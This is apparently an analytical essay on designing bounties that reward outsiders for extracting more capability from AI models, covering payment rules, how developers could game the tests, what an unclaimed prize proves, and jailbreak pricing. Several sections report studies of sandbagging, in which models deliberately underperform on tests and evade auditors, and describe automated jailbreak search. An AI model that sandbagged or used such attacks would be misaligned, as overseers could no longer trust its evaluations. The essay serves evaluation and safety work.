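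Experience with software flaws suggests caution about tying payouts to any severity score. Anthropic modelled its scale on CVSS, which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recently stopped using CVSS ratings to set the government's repair deadlines because they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. Similarly, a jailbreak matters less in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's computers.

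Resilient Cyber also doubts that a scale controlled by the companies whose models it rates will be credible. There is more reason for doubt when one of those companies is paying for the findings.

### When the developer pays

Under the log-odds formula, a developer that pays the winners can reduce its bill by testing its model properly. Suppose skilled outsiders could eventually get 75% from a model. If the developer reports 40%, it will owe $15,040. If it does more work and reports 60%, it will owe $6,930. The $8,110 it saves is what it would have paid an outsider for the same improvement, so the developer comes out ahead whenever its own staff can find a gain for less than the formula would pay.

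At this rate the incentive is tiny. A higher score could oblige the developer to delay a release or restrict its customers, which would cost far more than $8,110. Even at $1 million per unit, where the saving would be about $811,000, a developer might still prefer to report the lower score and pay the winners. Embarrassment is probably a stronger motive, because an outsider who beats the score by 20 points shows publicly how much the developer missed.

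A developer could also lower its bill by reporting a higher score than it had achieved. The organiser can prevent this by rerunning the developer's scaffold, but a version of the same tactic would be useful. The developer could declare a ceiling, such as 70%, that it believes nobody will exceed, and pay only for results above it. In return, it would have to choose its safeguards as if the model scored 70%. A higher ceiling would mean a smaller bill but heavier safeguards. The developer would then have money at stake on the claim that nobody will exceed the ceiling, which is the claim that matters for deciding whether the model is safe to release.

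#### Choosing tasks that nobody can improve on

The payment rule gives the developer another, worse way to save money, which is to choose tests on which outsiders can't raise the score. Suppose the model always solves 24 of a test's 60 tasks and no method could solve the other 36. Its score will stay at 40%. On another test, the model has a 40% chance of solving each task. Its expected score is also 40%, but a better scaffold could raise it.

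A developer that chose the first test would owe nothing, and its model would look well tested. It could get a similar result with a grader that rejects unusual solutions. It could also exploit the formula's cap by picking tasks so hard that the model scores zero, because entrants would then have to pass 5% before they earned anything.

One check is to run a basic scaffold alongside the developer's best one. If both score 40%, the developer's scaffold made little difference on that test. In Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF, by contrast, an improved scaffold did far better than the basic one with the same model. A small difference doesn't prove that the developer rigged the test, because some honest tests may have little room for improvement, but the organiser should still add other tasks before offering money. An evaluator with no stake in the result should choose those tasks after the developer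 has finalised its scaffold.

The easiest tactic for a developer is to report no score, replacing its numbers with a sentence about limited capabilities, so that entrants have nothing to beat. Any agreement to fund a bounty should therefore commit the developer to publishing results for its next models on the same tests.

#### Paying before anyone wins

A developer that pays only after a win saves money whenever the judge rejects an entry. That would give it another reason to dispute findings, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report developers already do with jailbreaks. The developer could press even an independent evaluator to reject doubtful claims.

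The developer could instead pay a nonrefundable deposit at the start, with any unclaimed prize money funding the evaluator's next contest. The developer would then save nothing if an entry were rejected. But if the deposit were a flat sum, the developer would also save nothing by reporting a higher score, and the financial reward for thorough testing would disappear.

The size of the deposit can restore that reward. Suppose the developer has to deposit the most that entrants could win, given its reported score and the 95% cap. A developer that reports 40% deposits $33,500, and one that reports 60% deposits $25,390. The difference is the same $8,110 as before, but the developer saves it by testing well before the contest and can do nothing afterwards to reduce its cost. It would pay more than under the original rule because it would be funding improvements that entrants might never find. It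 would also have a stronger reason to choose an easy test on which its model already scores 95%, because the required deposit would then be zero. The evaluator therefore has to settle the tasks before anyone calculates the deposit.

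## Who would enter and what an unclaimed bounty shows

A team that cares only about money will enter if its chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, is greater than the cost of the attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 200 hours of work, worth $100 each, plus $5,000 of computing, for a total of $25,000. If the prize is also $25,000, the team would have to be certain of winning just to break even. With a one-in-four chance, it would need a prize of $100,000 to break even.

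Payments that rise with the score help only a little. At the rate of $50,000 per unit of log-odds considered earlier, raising a score from 40% to 60% would earn about $40,500. The team would still need a 62% chance of reaching 60% before anyone else.

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, the cryptographer Schneier (1998) made a similar calculation for prizes that companies offered to anyone who could break their encryption. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of work, which was too little time to dig through the code. A $1 million prize began to look attractive, but few companies could afford one. Even then, an analyst might find nothing, lose to a faster rival or face a company that refused to pay. Schneier thought skilled people did better by taking paid work or studying systems they could publish papers about.

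If entrants judge their chances correctly and care only about money, their combined spending cannot exceed the prize multiplied by the chance that anyone wins it, however many teams enter. For example, if they see a 20% chance that somebody will beat the reported score, a $25,000 prize will attract at most $5,000 of work, or 50 hours at $100 an hour. A given prize will attract less work when the developer has a better reputation for testing, because entrants will think its score is harder to beat.

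### Making an attempt cheaper

An organiser can improve these odds without raising the prize. Free computing would reduce the team's cost to $20,000, and the chance of winning it needs to break even from 100% to 80%. Adding a $10,000 fee for a documented attempt, paid whether or not the team wins, would reduce that chance to 40%. Some teams might take the fee and do very little, so the organiser should invite people with a record of similar work and pay in instalments as they show what they have run. Palisade's direct invitations brought in only two teams, but Palisade offered just $7,500 in prizes.

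Ozment (2004) notes in *Bug Auctions* that testers must also learn how a product works before looking for flaws in it. They only have to do this once, and what they learn helps them find later flaws. Ozment therefore suggests starting with a high reward to draw people in, and committing to a minimum payout or duration, with a third party holding the money. An elicitation entrant might similarly spend most of those 200 hours learning how a model uses tools and where it stops before finishing a task. If the bounty continued with the developer's next model, a second attempt might take only 80 hours. With the same $5,000 of computing, it would cost $13,000, and the team would need a 52% chance of winning to break even.

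Many people would enter for reasons other than money. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on a scaffold that won them $750. Schneier lists prestige and boredom alongside money among analysts' motives. He attributes the success of the security company RSA's prizes for factoring large numbers to researchers' existing interest in factoring. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Levermore recommends leaderboards and a community around the contest, and suggests that a bounty could lead to work as a professional tester.

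According to the same report, the top 22 hackers on HackerOne had each earned over $1 million by 2022. This established market gives the best bounty hunters a lucrative alternative to a new contest with one prize.

Prestige depends on being able to talk about the work, so an organiser that imposes a strict non-disclosure agreement should expect to pay more.

### An unclaimed reward as a measurement

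If nobody wins, the developer will want to cite that as evidence that its reported score was right. The best argument for this comes from computer security. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it.

If a company pays $10,000 for a flaw, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same amount, so the cost to break was at most $10,000. Suppose the company then offers $10,000 for every new flaw and repairs each one. If reports eventually stop, Schechter infers that the cost is now at least $10,000, because anyone who could have found another flaw for less would have done so and kept the difference. The company can avoid overpaying by starting with a small reward and raising it over time. A tester who has found a flaw can wait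 for a higher reward, but risks losing it to someone else.

A developer cannot repair a capability, but it can raise the score to beat after each win. The bounty has gone unclaimed in Schechter's sense once nobody beats the latest best score. If the reward is $25,000, his argument would then imply that beating that score costs at least $25,000. Even if that is true, it is modest reassurance, because a criminal gang or a government could spend far more.

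A rising reward would also work less well here, because a team could hold back a winning scaffold until the reward went up, leaving a misleadingly low score in place.

#### Why nobody may have claimed it

Schechter's inference works only if capable people knew about the reward, had the access they needed and thought it was worth trying to claim. Schneier imagines a $10,000 prize for breaking into his house and stealing a book. If nobody claims it, competent burglars may not have heard about it, or one may have looked around and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

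The access entrants are given can by itself decide a bounty's result. In the mid-1980s, the designers of an encryption method called FEAL published a scrambled file and offered a prize to the first person who could read it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by other means and now agree that it was badly flawed. The contest had tested only one narrow kind of attack. An elicitation bounty that gave entrants only the public version of a model would repeat the mistake, because it would mainly test the model's safeguards.

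Ozment adds that an unclaimed reward also reflects the risk and inconvenience of claiming it. Entrants who doubt that the judge is fair will demand a larger prize for the same work, so an untrustworthy organiser could make a model look harder to improve than it is.

### Counting the attempts

An organiser can learn much more from who tried, and how hard, than from the size of the prize. Suppose 30 equally capable teams work independently and all fail. If each had a 9.5% chance of success, the chance of all 30 failing would be 0.905^30, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore just under 10%. Statisticians approximate this bound with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of failures.

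If the true success rate were at that upper bound of 9.5%, ten more such teams would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the organiser would need 299 failures and no successes.

It would also need to be sure that the attempts were serious and independent. If 25 of the 30 teams gave up after an afternoon, only five serious attempts failed, and the upper bound rises to 45%. Schneier asked whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have done 1,000 hours of analysis or have all tried the same things. Thirty teams that made small changes to the same public scaffold would be much closer to one attempt than to 30.

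Kaur (2026) gives a rough correction for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The organiser divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of attempts in a group of similar ones and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely results within a group agree. If the 30 teams fall into six groups of five and ρ is 0.5, they count as ten attempts, and the upper bound is about 26%. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as a separate attempt. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last result, has made one attempt.

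None of these bounds applies to a different system. Anthropic's prototype safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attack, but attackers broke a less restrictive version within a week.

#### What to record

The organiser should ask entrants to register before they start, then log their hours, spending and main approaches. Ozment suggests rewarding testers who register in advance, perhaps with a lower fee for submitting a report, because the organiser otherwise cannot know how many people are looking. Free computing would be a better reward in an elicitation bounty, because the organiser could give it only to entrants who agree to keep a log and would automatically get a record of spending. The organiser should keep the number of entrants secret until the end, since Ozment warns that testers who know how few rivals they have can agree to hold out for more money.

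Testers already measure safeguards by how long they take to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the British institute's testers needed about five hours to find jailbreaks for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time some models lasted rose from ten minutes to seven hours, though testers eventually broke all of them. An unclaimed prize would not have shown that improvement.

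If entrants submit code, the organiser also learns how close the losing entries came. Suppose the reported score is 40%, the prize requires 46%, and nobody wins. Thirty serious entries scoring between 35% and 41% would suggest that common methods can't raise the score much further. Several entries scoring 45% would suggest that a slightly better team could win.

### What FAR.AI's prices measure

An evaluator can run the search itself and add up the cost instead of waiting for someone to claim a reward. FAR.AI did this for safeguards in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks that can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. They ran 1,000 random combinations against each of four models, and another 500 that experts had put together. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than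 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The price of a universal jailbreak is roughly the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
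| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 | 0 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, because the search found nothing on those two models. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as about 0.3%, and there might be successes that this kind of search would never find.

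The prices also depend heavily on who is searching for jailbreaks. On Gemini, 46% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful but often cost more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that the prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they show how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what it would sell for. Still, readers can see how many attacks FAR.AI tried and what kinds, which an unclaimed prize does not show.

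#### A price for extra capability

To measure capability this way, an evaluator would have to use a helpful-only model and search for higher scores on a fixed set of tasks. The result would be a series of prices for gaining 5, 10 or 20 points over the reported score. The search would combine parts of scaffolds, such as planning steps, memory, tools and retries. Palisade's gains on InterCode came mostly from mundane changes like these, so a random search might find substantial gains, but it could not invent a tool that was missing from the parts it was given.

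The search would cost far more than FAR.AI's search did. If a hacking task costs $10 to run, running a 60-task test once costs $600, and testing 1,000 random scaffolds would cost $600,000. Screening the scaffolds on ten tasks each would cut that to $100,000, not counting the reruns needed to rule out luck.

### Checking that entrants could have won

Thirty failures mean little if none of the teams could have found a gap that was there. Kaur gives a formula for how much a failed search should change our minds:

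Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In an elicitation bounty, n is the number of independent teams that failed. Each team's chance of winning is q₁ if the model has a large elicitation gap and q₀ if it does not, since a win would then result from luck or bad judging. Multiplying the initial odds of a large gap by Λ gives the odds after n failures. The table below assumes even initial odds and a q₀ of 1%.

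| Teams that failed | Chance that each would find a real gap (q₁) | Λ | Remaining probability of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.81 | 45% |
| 30 | 5% | 0.29 | 22% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.033 | 3% |

Failure by five strong teams is much better evidence of safety than failure by 30 weak ones. Kaur also shows how to decide when the evidence is enough. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, the likelihood ratio Λ has to fall to 0.01. In the bounty, seven teams would have to fail if each had a 50% chance of winning against an unsafe model, or 112 if each had a 5% chance.

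Loose judging also makes an unclaimed prize weaker evidence. If lax rules gave a team a 40% chance of winning without any real gap, five failures by strong teams would give a Λ of only 0.40. The reruns that keep an organiser from paying lucky entrants also make an unclaimed prize more informative.

#### Positive controls

Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the capability in question, since an organiser can't infer q₁ from entrants' qualifications. If entrants usually find the capability in the control, their failure to find it in another model is some evidence that the other model lacks it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed on them.

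Even specialists can do badly at a test of this kind. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained some of them to sandbag, which means performing below their actual ability. These models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove that the ability was still there. The team also gave the models misleading quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

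After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team was right about one model out of five. It had missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three ordinary models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but was still right about only two of the five.

The training worked much better than the verdicts suggest. Training a model on one correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagger. But it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. That would matter less in a bounty, where entrants only have to raise the score. Most entrants would use prompts and scaffolds, though, and prompting did not reliably recover the hidden abilities. They would lack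 the one method that consistently worked unless the organiser agreed to train the model on examples they sent in.

A password-locked model is also an imperfect stand-in for a model that its developer has tested badly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) cautions that the lock may work differently inside the model from whatever hides a capability naturally, and that the result depends on how well the researchers locked it. In a scaffold contest, the model may just need a debugger or more time, rather than have a hidden ability.

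#### A control for a scaffold contest

A better control would be a gap of the kind the bounty is meant to find. Suppose an evaluator has raised an older model's score from 40% to 58% with a new scaffold and published nothing about it. The organiser could give entrants that model and the new one under code names, with a baseline and the same prize for each. Entrants would not know which was the control, so they would have no reason to try harder on one than the other.

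If five of ten teams found a gain of that size on the control, the estimate of q₁ would be 50%. If all ten then failed on the new model, Λ would be about 0.001. But with only ten teams, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. At 19%, Λ would be 0.13, which is still useful evidence but more than 100 times weaker. An organiser should report the more cautious figure of 0.13.

The control would roughly double a team's work, and the team would want payment for it. At the earlier rates, paying ten teams for the control alone would cost $250,000, so the organiser might have to use a smaller test. Even a fully funded control would be biased, because it can contain only a gap that somebody has already found, and the gaps that matter most may be harder to find.

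### What attackers could extract and what a model might withhold

Redwood Research distinguishes between two upper bounds that a developer might want. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model through prompting, scaffolding or further training. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might be if something in ordinary use brought out behaviour that never appeared in testing, including cases where the model had been sandbagging.

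An elicitation bounty mainly gives evidence about what people could extract from a model, because its entrants stand in for attackers. Redwood suggests judging such stand-ins by comparing their labour and skill with the attackers'. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and each member would probably be more skilled. Thirty entrants who each worked 200 hours would put in 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. That might well be more than a small criminal group would put into one model, but a government's hackers could easily do more.

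The comparison also goes out of date as scaffolds improve. Redwood proposes repeating the test periodically, which works as long as the developer still controls the model. If the weights are public, the stand-ins would have to match everyone who might ever work on the model, and Redwood doubts any developer could arrange that.

A bounty provides much weaker evidence about what a model might be withholding. An observer cannot tell whether a team failed because the model was sandbagging or because it lacked the skill. Redwood thought that models at the time of its analysis could not sandbag in a carefully targeted way, in which case prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. Taylor and colleagues think the risk is nearer, since leading models can already recognise some tests and imitate weaker models.

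If sandbagging is plausible, Redwood recommends training the model on tasks like the dangerous one, but this can miss sandbagging on tasks left out of training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five of them. If the model underperformed only on one of the other five, the training would not have targeted that behaviour. Human examples may also be poor guides to what a model can do. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training them to copy people might make them worse.

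Entrants also don't show what a model would do unprompted. They are pushing it towards a particular result, so their failure doesn't rule out that some ordinary request would set off dangerous behaviour nobody had thought to look for. But if a winning entrant's training examples produced a sudden jump in score from very little data, the developer would have good reason to investigate whether the model had been holding back.

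### Compared with hiring an evaluator

A developer could instead spend the $25,000 on a contract, which would guarantee 200 hours of work from people whose skills it had checked, plus $5,000 of computing. The contractor could use a helpful-only model, train it if sandbagging was a concern, and report what it had tried even if it found nothing. A $25,000 prize costs nothing unless somebody wins it, but it may attract no work. A contractor's report of 200 fruitless hours is better evidence than an unclaimed prize.

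One contractor still makes only one attempt, however long its report is. By Kaur's formula, if a team has a 50% chance of finding a gap that exists, its failure only halves the odds that there is one. Levermore observes that contracted outside testers are less varied than bounty hunters, but expects bounty hunters to take part less consistently and to understand the system less well.

An organiser could get some of both by paying several unconnected teams for logged work on the new model and a control, plus a bonus for any improvement. Seven teams at $25,000 each would cost $175,000, not counting the control. If each team really had a 50% chance of finding a gap, seven failures would meet Kaur's standard for cases where a mistake is 100 times as bad as a delay. The organiser could also leave the prize open to everyone else, in case its invitations had missed a strong team, as Palisade's did.
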